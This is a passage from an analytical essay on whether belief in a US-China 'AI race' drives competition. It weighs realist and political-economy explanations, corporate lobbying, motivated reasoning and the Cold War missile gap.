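Another way to estimate what would happen without the belief is to look at industries where nobody expects the leader to gain lasting dominance. If the two governments compete over those too, they don't need that expectation to compete.

The United States and China also fight over telecoms and batteries. The United States restricted Huawei's supplies, pressed its allies to keep the company out of their networks, and paid small American carriers to remove its equipment. In batteries, where Chinese companies lead, the United States raised tariffs and, from 2024, denied a tax credit to buyers of electric cars containing Chinese battery components. China restricted exports of some battery-making technology in 2025.

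The United States and China also compete over shipbuilding, which has little to do with superintelligence. An American trade investigation found that China's share of the tonnage built worldwide rose from less than 5 per cent in 1999 to more than half in 2023. In October 2025 the United States began charging fees on Chinese-built and Chinese-operated ships at its ports, and China charged American ships in return. In November the two governments suspended the fees for a year.

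Each government tends to withhold technology where it leads and to protect its own producers where it trails. The United States limits exports of chips and puts tariffs on batteries, while China limits exports of battery technology and subsidises chips. We would expect this from states concerned with their relative positions. Many of these technologies also have military uses. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) links American problems in drones, batteries, mobile phones and other industries to weapons that often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against.

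So the two states would compete to some extent even without the strict race belief. The comparison can't establish that fear for national security produced this rivalry, because economic interests also play a part. American trade unions asked for the shipbuilding investigation, and battery makers gain from tariffs whether or not there is a conflict over Taiwan. These industries also aren't entirely free of race talk. In 2019 President Trump called 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, a race that America must win.

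It is even harder to use the comparison to measure how much the belief intensifies competition, because any extra effort the two governments put into AI over batteries could have other causes. AI may matter more than batteries to armies and economies even if it never brings decisive advantage, and so deserve more effort on ordinary realist grounds. The United States also has a lead in advanced chips that it can try to protect, whereas in shipbuilding it has almost nothing to withhold. Telecoms may be the closest match, since networks are also useful to both armies and economies. There, Washington concentrated on Huawei and a few other companies, while the 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips for the whole of China. Belief in a decisive advantage could explain the broader approach, but so could the experience with Huawei, which had shown officials how much China depended on American chip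 technology.

The belief also seems to have added less to the competition than it could have. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is not yet subject to the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Officials would presumably have imposed both if they were certain that the first to reach superintelligence would rule the world.

### What realism leaves unexplained

Policy can change in a year, much faster than the distribution of power. China grew quickly through the 1990s and 2000s, and for most of that time the United States helped it. Presidents of both parties renewed its trade privileges and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Mearsheimer thinks they should have slowed China down, partly by strictly controlling exports of advanced technology in fields such as electronics. His advice shows that a realist can argue for something like the chip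 controls without mentioning AI, but Washington ignored it for about 25 years.

Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, thinks American leaders held back from competing with China for decades because they believed misguided liberal theories that trade would make China democratic and peaceful. In his reply to Ikenberry and Nathan, he quotes a 1995 article in which Joseph Nye, then at the Pentagon, argued that if the United States tried to contain China, "Enmity would become a self-fulfilling prophecy." If a belief about how rivalries start can restrain competition, another belief could presumably intensify it.

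The theory also becomes hard to test if realists explain US containment of the Soviet Union as realist logic and US help for China's growth as a mistake. Realists had trouble identifying the threat in advance, too. In the same debate, John Ikenberry recalled a report, leaked in 1992, that was realist in spirit. In it, Pentagon advisers said the United States should prevent any new superpower from emerging, and named Germany and Japan as the potential challengers.

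Another difficulty is that realism is about states, while private companies build the leading AI systems in the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what the companies make. It cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. The government can also try to compel companies. According to CFR, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even while using its model in operations in Iran. These cases show that the state can use private AI, but not that national security is why companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

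Washington has also let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which counts against the view that concern for relative gains governs American policy.

### Why realists disagree about beliefs

Some realists have always treated beliefs about technology as important. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that anarchy is much more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Under those conditions, even states that want only safety have reason to arm quickly and perhaps to strike first. When defending is easier and the weapons can be told apart, states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours. Jervis emphasised that leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence is easier. In 1914 Europe's governments expected attack to succeed, so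 they hurried into war. As Horowitz notes, machine guns and barbed wire helped to produce a stalemate in the trenches instead.

Charles Glaser applied similar reasoning to China in a 2011 *Foreign Affairs* article, arguing that realism need not be pessimistic. The Pacific Ocean and the two countries' nuclear weapons make it very hard for either to conquer the other, so each can stay fairly safe while the other grows stronger. Glaser accepted Waltz's account of anarchy but expected a much milder rivalry than Mearsheimer did.

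The strict race belief undermines Glaser's reasons for optimism. An official who thinks AI resembles electricity can expect its effects to spread gradually and the nuclear deterrent to hold, but one who thinks superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power will conclude that attack is about to become far easier than defence. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Two realists could look at the same figures for Chinese growth and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome the nuclear deterrent.

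*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) analyses the case for racing to superintelligence as an argument about states that mainly want to survive. The argument works only if those states also know that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, since a state that did not know this would not necessarily race. Anarchy gives states a reason to care about AI, but it justifies a race to superintelligence only if they also believe superintelligence could bring that advantage.

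Belief in an AI race could even imply that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is about to end. A state that could permanently dominate all others would be such an authority. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepted that his theory would no longer apply if the conditions it assumed disappeared. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance would face a deadline for preventing it, which ordinary competition over relative gains does not involve.

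Realists also disagree about how states deal with unlikely dangers. Some assume that states prepare for the worst that could happen, in which case the possibility of a decisive advantage would be enough to drive competition, even if officials thought it improbable. Others assume that states weigh the odds and accept some military risk for a large economic gain. American policy toward China before 2017 fits the second assumption better.

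When critics complained that his theory couldn't explain particular policies, Waltz replied that he never meant it to. The theory describes the pressures on states, and he thought we also need to know about their internal politics to predict how they will respond. Mearsheimer gives structure a larger role. Sun Zhe, a Chinese scholar of international relations, had objected that if careful leaders can avoid a war, then structure alone does not determine the future. Mearsheimer answered that security competition is inescapable although war is not, and that the pressures of anarchy "eclipse" the debates inside each country. On this view, liberal beliefs delayed the rivalry without preventing it, and Biden's conversion was to be expected once China had become strong.

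The reply is persuasive that the two states would compete, but much less persuasive that they would compete as hard, because a belief that can delay a rivalry by decades can also affect how dangerous it becomes. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) adds that dubious claims about China, including two in Mearsheimer's essay, were gaining acceptance among American security officials and could distort policy. If officials compete harder because they have read that competition is inevitable, realism is itself one of the beliefs intensifying the competition.

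A realist could still argue that states don't stay badly wrong about technology for long, because they suffer when they misjudge the balance of power and learn from it. The generals of 1914 found out within months that attacking was harder than they had thought. But officials who overestimate superintelligence can't yet learn this way, because nobody has built it or fought against it.

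## Who gains from the race story, and does their gain explain it?

If officials cannot learn from experience how much superintelligence would matter, they have to rely on other people's estimates. Many of the people best placed to judge are employed by companies that build AI or invest in it. The political-economy explanation starts from this dependence. In this view, policy follows the interests of the firms, agencies and investors who gain from it, and the race story spread through Washington because it was useful to them.

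This explanation depends on how unevenly a policy's gains and costs can be spread. Suppose that a tax credit for data centres costs the public $3.4 billion a year and that five companies share the money equally. Each company gains $680 million, enough to justify spending heavily on lobbying. Each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States loses $10, too little for most of them to contact Congress about. The companies may therefore win the credit even if it does the country no good. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) similarly describes American AI policy as giving a few firms public investment and help with sites and energy, while the public pays through taxes and higher electricity bills.

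Many industries could gain in this way but don't get what they ask for. AI companies can also appeal to national security, which makes their requests harder to refuse. Outsiders struggle to check claims about a foreign threat when the companies know the technology best. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign power's capabilities.

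The appeal to security also makes opposition look disloyal, which sugar growers' case for a subsidy would not do. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

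### When American companies stopped defending China

Washington helped China grow for about 25 years. Mearsheimer blames misguided liberal theories, but the sociologist Ho-fung Hung argues that Washington did it because large American companies wanted it to. *Clash of Empires* (Hung, 2022) points out that the two countries traded and cooperated in the 1990s and 2000s despite their ideological gap. Hung argues that relations soured because American companies' interests in China changed.

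Trade unions, steelmakers and defence hawks were already asking for a harder line on China in the 1990s, but companies that hoped to sell or manufacture there had more influence. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reported Hung as saying that Beijing offered these companies promises and favours, and that in return they lobbied Washington to drop the human rights conditions it had placed on Chinese trade.

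After about 2010 the Chinese state increasingly helped its own companies at the expense of foreign ones. *From Complementarity to Rivalry*, in which Medeiros and Trebat build on Hung's work, describes what happened to two companies that had defended China. AT&T had lobbied hard for better trade relations, but then lost its place in the Chinese market to local firms. Caterpillar dominated construction machinery sales in China until Chinese competitors took part of the market. It then changed sides in the dispute over whether Washington should punish China for holding down its currency. In 2010, 19 business groups and companies complained to the White House that new Chinese rules posed "an immediate danger to US companies".

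Companies could help bring about a confrontation with China just by no longer preventing one. According to Hung, they fiercely resisted when unions and conservative Republicans tried to block China's trade privileges in the 1990s, but reacted tepidly to President Trump's tariffs. If he is right, a study of what companies say will miss this influence.

Medeiros and Trebat also make a comparison with Japan, which helps to separate commercial motives from military ones. Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese companies raised their share of the world market for one type of memory chip from roughly 30 to 75 per cent. An association of American chipmakers, including Intel and Motorola, demanded punitive measures, and business leaders said that Japan had succeeded through espionage and unfair government help. Under threat of sanctions, Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its exports and reserve a fifth of its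 own market for foreign producers. According to the AI Now Institute, fear of Japanese dominance in AI also helped the Reagan administration launch the Strategic Computing Initiative that decade, which spent a billion dollars of public money and did not meet its own goals.

Japan was an ally that relied on American protection, so Americans had no military reason to fear its chipmakers. American industry and the government still treated Japanese success as a threat to the nation. This is good evidence that commercial rivalry can produce this alarm without a security dilemma. But the dispute with Japan ended in a deal. Medeiros and Trebat think a deal with China is much less likely because China has an independent military and Washington cannot easily dictate terms to it. Commercial interests may be enough to start a conflict over technology, but military rivalry seems to make the conflict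 with China harder to resolve.

Hung's evidence is mainly that companies and politicians changed their minds about China at around the same time. Leung (2024), in *Strong Businesses and Weak Politicians*, looked for a connection between particular companies and particular politicians. Leung used a language model to sort what companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American firms, wrote about China in their annual reports from 2017 to 2023. Some called it an important market, while others complained that Chinese firms had violated their patents. Leung sorted the tweets of every member of Congress in a similar way and matched companies to politicians through lobbying records. Politicians were more likely to criticise China on trade and technology if companies that reported intellectual property violations had lobbied them. The result held after Leung allowed for party, ideology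 and how often each politician tweeted, at least for Trump's first term.

Leung's result supports Hung, but companies choose whom to lobby, and a company with a grievance against China may seek out politicians who already share it. The study also concerns trade and technology in general, so it can't show whether companies persuaded anyone that AI is a race.

The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that American companies were too divided to form a united front against China, and that a security dilemma explains the backlash better. Medeiros and Trebat reply that the state does not define national security alone, because corporations and the wealthy fund and control the think tanks and policy groups where officials and experts work out what it means. Yet they concede that Washington sometimes acts against the interests of particular companies, citing export controls and the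 boycott of Huawei, a major customer of American chipmakers, as clear examples. This concession matters a great deal for explaining the AI competition, because export controls are among its most important measures. It means the interests of the companies most directly affected did not decide those measures, at least at first.

### What the companies said and what they wanted

Hung wrote about the wider rivalry before ChatGPT appeared. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, gives the fullest account of how the industry has talked about China and AI. Lu's history for Transformer draws on that paper, so the two count as one source. The history follows the race story from 2017 to 2026 and compares what companies and their allies said about China with what they were seeking from Washington.

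Other critics often rely on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that many of those who promote the race story "stand to benefit from it directly", and Rendall and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI Now Institute assembled much of the earlier evidence separately.

Facebook provided one of the first examples. In April 2018 the Senate questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He warned that if America restricted innovations such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A news photographer captured his notes. *US-China AI Race* (AI Now Institute, 2023) recounts that they included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. Two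 years earlier Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. The notes show that Facebook had prepared the China argument in advance to protect itself, but not whether Zuckerberg believed it.

Other companies soon used the argument against new laws. In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google argued in a paper that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security, partly because limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then sent Congress a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed a federal privacy bill by arguing that America was in "a global race with China" over AI.

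The race story also entered government through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired. Its other members included executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It proposed more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Several members' companies sell computing to the government and stood to gain from those proposals. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its director continued the work in a privately funded organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

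But the commission did more than ask for what large technology companies wanted. It also called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, because the high cost of computing was shutting out start-ups. The AI Now Institute argues that this concern had little effect on the proposals that followed. One was a shared national computing resource for researchers, which would probably have had to rent its computers from the companies that already dominated the market.

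In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House the following March, according to Transformer, and cited it in support of every proposal. Google's submission that month described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

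Military suppliers stood to gain most directly from the race story. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's total AI budget request slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, which was slower growth than the commission had hoped for.

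The industry also spent heavily on politics. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Their gifts made up about 2.5 per cent of the record $239 million the fund raised, so they are unlikely to have bought much influence on their own. Much larger sums went to super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched one called Leading the Future, which had raised more than $100 million by May 2026. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more, one to influence AI policy in California.

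Hiring people from the industry may have mattered more than donations, because they already know how the industry sees the world without lobbyists telling them. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology advisers, came from Scale AI.

### From gain to cause

Many of the people who told the race story gained from it, but the record does not yet show that they or Washington came to believe it because of what those people stood to gain.

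Sometimes the belief comes first and the gain follows. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He now profits if governments and companies build what his essays called for, but the simplest reading is that he invested in what he already expected. Similarly, anyone who thinks AI will decide the century's balance of power has a good reason to found or join an AI company. Those who do so gain a financial stake in AI, even if money played no part in forming their beliefs.

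Rapid improvement in AI models may also lead companies to expect larger profits and generals to worry more about China's models. Expected profits and alarm would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Companies may also have adopted a fear that Washington already had. Samm Sacks said that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done, which implies that her audience was already receptive. Likewise, He and Heeks trace the story of an AI cold war mainly to state actors and policy pundits. Lobbyists tend to use arguments their listeners already find persuasive. They might promise jobs to a senator from a state with high unemployment, for example, but that wouldn't mean they had created the senator's interest in jobs.

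The strict version of the belief also had backers who were not selling anything. Several of the people behind the first chip controls had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. The centre's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose concerns include global catastrophes. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic, so it was not wholly separate from the industry. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the connection. These ties don't discredit the people who took the foundation's money, and profit is a poor explanation of why someone at a research institute came to fear that AI could end in disaster.

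Companies that want opposite policies both use the race story. Anthropic argues that America must keep advanced chips from China to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to let the company sell China its H20 chip, he argued that America would be better off if China depended on American designs, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Each company's interest may well explain which policy it says will win the race, but it is harder to see how opposing interests could explain why both companies talk about winning.

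Political economists can answer that a story that helps almost anyone who wants something from Washington will spread faster than one that helps a single company. This is plausible, but the story is that useful only because officials accept it. We would still need to know why they accept it, and the reason might be the fear of a rising China that realists describe.

Some companies have also supported rules that would cost them money. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047, after amendments, probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Critics have reason to be wary of such support. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, notes that Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months.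 A large company may also welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But if we treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as signs of self-interest, nothing a company does could be evidence against the self-interest explanation.

### What would have happened without the story?

Most of this evidence comes from people who looked for cases in which someone mentioned a race with China. They found many, but these cases alone can't show how much the mention mattered. Suppose companies won 15 of 20 campaigns in which they invoked China, and also 15 of 20 similar campaigns in which they didn't. Those results would give no evidence that invoking China helped.

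American technology companies were getting favours from government well before anyone spoke of a race with Beijing. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Move Fast, Break Things* (2026), the Harvard researcher Nur Laiq describes how American states, each hoping to become the next Silicon Valley, competed for high-tech firms by offering tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation. They did not need a foreign enemy as a reason to do so. Congress might also have given data centres faster permits without the race story, simply because data centres bring investment.

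The campaign against SB 1047 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the China argument. Responsible Statecraft reports that opponents also relied on the ordinary economic argument that regulation would hold back innovation. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people were using them in risky settings. The warning about China may have frightened some Californians or some of the governor's advisers, but the bill could easily have failed without it.

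The argument has failed at times too. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to resist foreign ones. Around the same time, Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which made it harder to cite the Chinese threat as a reason to leave large American companies alone. Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race without it, and Congress dropped it anyway. These failures show that invoking China is not enough to win a policy fight. To find out how much it helps, researchers would have to compare similar proposals whose supporters did and did not invoke China, including those forgotten because they failed.

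Another way to argue that gain explains the race story is to ask first whether the policy it supports works. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. The idea makes sense only if faster development brings a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down, and the extra speed improves national security more than the loss of rules harms it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead would not last. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. He also warns that less oversight would make it easier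 to use AI for disinformation and biological weapons, which would endanger the United States as well as other countries.

Abiri concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. But even if deregulation makes America less safe, people may support it because they are mistaken about its effects. Abiri allows for this when he adds that the public is "primed to see competition everywhere", and cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on why human psychology favours hawkish policies. If such a bias is strong enough, the idea could have become popular without any help from the industry. Evidence that a policy fails is a reason to ask why it persists, but does not establish that financial interests sustain it.

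### What the critics can reply

Critics of the industry do not have to prove that companies invented the race story. Lu accepts that some who tell it are sincere but argues that it distorts policy "whatever the motivations". On this view, companies spent heavily on advertisements, think tanks and campaign groups to spread an existing fear that might otherwise have stayed with a few China specialists. The belief would then be partly a mediator, since companies' interests would have strengthened it and officials would have acted on it.

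Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, told Responsible Statecraft that very experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works". Lobbyists probably do notice what persuades officials. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their tone when he brought up China, and began to say that American companies had to succeed. His account is closer to a test than a list of speeches is, because it compares the same people before and after they heard the argument. But Andreessen was judging his own persuasiveness, and officials may agree politely with an investor in a meeting and then vote as they had intended.

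Critics can also point to people who changed their minds when their interests changed. Zuckerberg courted Beijing and later warned the Senate about it. Schmidt once argued for keeping Google in China, even after a major cyberattack on the company in 2009, because he thought its presence would help the country become more open (Northrop 2022, *The Bridge Builder*). He later led the call to compete with China. Comparing one person at two times is useful because character and background stay the same, but the evidence is weaker because China changed. Between those dates it published its plan to lead the world in AI, and its companies became serious competitors, so a disinterested observer might have changed their mind as well.

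The variety of companies' requests may be the best evidence that self-interest shapes how they use the race story. OpenAI cited China in support of requests ranging from looser copyright rules to more electricity. Someone who started with a worry about China and worked out what America should do would probably propose some measures that were expensive for AI companies, such as strict security rules to stop Chinese spies from stealing their models. If a company asks only for things it would have wanted anyway, it probably chose its requests first and added China afterwards. In that case, belief in a race would explain little of what the company asked for, though it might still explain why officials agreed.

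## Can people believe a story that serves their interests?

A company that decides what it wants and then looks for a reason may come to believe the reason, so belief in an AI race can begin as an excuse and become a conviction. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder described how this can happen to governments. He wanted to explain why great powers so often harm themselves with aggressive policies, as Germany and Japan did in the first half of the twentieth century.

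### From bargain to belief

Snyder's explanation begins with groups that each want something expensive and cannot get it alone. Suppose shipbuilders want a battle fleet, landowners want a tariff on foreign grain and generals want more regiments, and each group controls 20 per cent of the seats in parliament. None of them can pass its own bill, but if each votes for all three bills, they have 60 per cent and all get what they want. Political scientists call this trade logrolling.

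The groups can't easily tell the public that they want money, so each claims that the country's survival depends on its part of the bargain. They say that the fleet will deter a naval rival, home-grown grain will feed the country during a blockade, and a larger army can strike first. The politicians who hold the coalition together repeat all three claims. A claim like this is a strategic myth if it is false or exaggerated and serves the groups who spread it. Snyder's test, which Kaufmann (2004) quotes in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, is whether the claim would lose credibility under "rigorous, disinterested, public evaluation".

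If a self-serving story is repeated enough, people come to believe it, often including those who first told it. In *Imperial Temptations* (2003), Snyder describes Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers as knowing manipulators, but their audiences, including the generation that formed the Nazi movement, believed the nationalist ideology completely. Snyder calls this process "blowback", a term he credits to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

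By then the policy is hard to abandon, even for those who started it. The fleet alarms the naval power, the tariff angers the neighbour that exports grain, and the army frightens them both, so the country has more enemies than any one group wanted. A landowner might be willing to give up the fleet, but that would end the bargain that protects the tariff, and voters who think the country is surrounded would object to any retreat. Snyder found that in several cases the ruling groups lost power sooner because of this. The American government's refusal to slow down when leading AI companies asked it to in 2026 may be a recent example of blowback.

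In this theory, the belief's causal role changes over time. It starts as a mediator, because interests produce the claims and the claims win support for the policy. Once people who were never part of the bargain believe it, the belief can outlast those interests or work against them, and so becomes an independent cause.

The 2025 Action Plan offered something to AI companies, data centre builders, exporters and opponents of China, all in the name of winning one race. This looks like logrolling, but a government that sincerely wanted to win might have chosen the same measures. To show logrolling, we would need evidence that some of these groups supported measures they did not want in return for ones they did.

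The strict race belief also resembles the myths that Snyder studied, which he grouped under three premises: gains and losses accumulate, attackers have the advantage, and threats make other states cooperate. Believers in the race similarly expect a small lead in AI to grow, superintelligence to let its owner disarm everyone else, and a large American lead to make China negotiate. Snyder called the older premises myths because they repeatedly proved wrong, as threatened states joined forces and fought back. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so there is no comparable record against which to test the race belief. The resemblance is a good reason to examine the belief carefully, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

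Blowback has also had little time to take effect in AI, since Americans began to fear losing an AI race only in 2017. But officials and advisers turn over much faster than generations do. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes new leaders who grow up hearing exaggerated threats and learn to repeat them, either because they believe them or because repeating them seems politically safe. Transformer reports that many of the most influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington now assume that the race is a fact.

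### How interest shapes honest judgment

Snyder's theory is mostly about groups. Psychologists have studied a similar process in individuals, called motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they would like to reach, usually without noticing.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether people believe what serves their interests in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of participants documents from a real lawsuit over a Texas motorcycle accident, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating a settlement, each participant privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Exaggerating could only have lost them the bonus, yet the plaintiffs' guesses were much higher than the defendants'.

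The researchers also varied when the participants learned their roles. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the documents made guesses about $18,500 apart on average, and 28 per cent of them failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle. The participants' interests affected how they read the evidence, and the resulting beliefs led some of them into costly disputes, so belief was a mediator in this experiment. Motivated reasoning can also produce belief as a by-product, if someone forms a convenient belief about a decision they would have made anyway.

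These participants had held their roles for less than an afternoon and had little money at stake. An executive may spend years in a role and have a fortune depending on it, which could make the bias stronger. But people often choose to work in AI because they already think it's important, so we can't assume that everything an executive believes about China comes from the job.

### Winning without persuading

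Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), argued that researchers often cannot know people's motives, so they proposed studying what people say in public and what their opponents can answer. They used the term "rhetorical coercion" for cases where a speaker frames a demand so that opponents have no reply their audience would accept. The opponents then give way without changing their minds. Their main example was the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders cited this service in demanding equal rights, and Jewish politicians who had long linked citizenship to military service found it hard to refuse them.

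Suppose a senator thinks a subsidy for data centres is a waste of money. If its sponsor calls it a jobs bill, the senator can reply that each job costs too much. If the sponsor says China will win the AI race without it, the senator needs an answer that doesn't sound like indifference to China winning. There are good answers, for example that a lead in AI may not last, but explaining them takes longer than accusing the senator of indifference.

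Officials sometimes choose an argument because it is hard to oppose. The Bush administration had several reasons for invading Iraq in 2003, but Kaufmann quotes Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, as saying that officials settled on weapons of mass destruction, "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Kaufmann also thinks it mattered that officials redefined the danger from Iraq. Before 2002 the debate was about containing a regional bully, which most experts thought possible, and afterwards about preventing an attack on the United States.

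In Krebs and Jackson's account, a publicly accepted story affects what happens by limiting what opponents can say, even though the speaker's private belief in it may be a by-product or may not exist. If the audience feared China before any lobbyist mentioned it, the story is an independent cause of competition that the lobbyist exploits. If years of lobbying created that fear, the story is a mediator through which the lobbyists' interests drive competition.

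### The missile gap

All three theories can be applied to an earlier American fear of falling behind, the "missile gap." After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans came to believe it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. Like the AI race, the missile gap came with a deadline. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that a government-appointed commission had warned of a year of maximum danger, around 1961, when the Soviet Union might be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack.

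According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA estimated in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force estimated 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force, because they would justify building more American missiles. Kaplan described Air Force officers showing slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggesting that it might hide a missile. The Army and the Navy had less to gain from a race in long-range missiles, and their estimates were much lower. We would expect this pattern if interests shaped judgment, but we can't tell from it whether the officers were biased or dishonest.

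Many people sincerely believed in the missile gap. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Laboratories before joining the CIA, told the same audience that engineers in the industry thought the United States was behind. They had contracts with the Air Force and were under its influence, so their interests probably shaped their belief, which in turn shaped what they did. But interest doesn't explain everyone's mistake. The CIA didn't sell missiles, yet its analysts were reluctant to accept their own low estimates because they had assumed that Moscow was preparing to strike first, which would have taken more than a few dozen missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

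John F. Kennedy gained politically from the missile gap, campaigning on it in 1958 and again when he ran for president in 1960. Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that the head of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles in July 1960. That October, Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately take the Air Force's side, because American spy planes had not photographed all of the Soviet Union.

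President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but could not fully answer his critics without revealing secret sources. His vice-president, Richard Nixon, who was running against Kennedy, kept quiet for the same reason, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. Much like the people Krebs and Jackson describe, they had no acceptable reply, but in their case the reason was secrecy. When the head of the CIA refused to discuss a new estimate with senators in 1960, one of them asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day's *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

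Satellite pictures showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. The first successful spy satellite returned pictures in August 1960. Kaplan said that senior officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no missile gap, or that it was in America's favour. A satellite mission late that year proved this definitively. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961.

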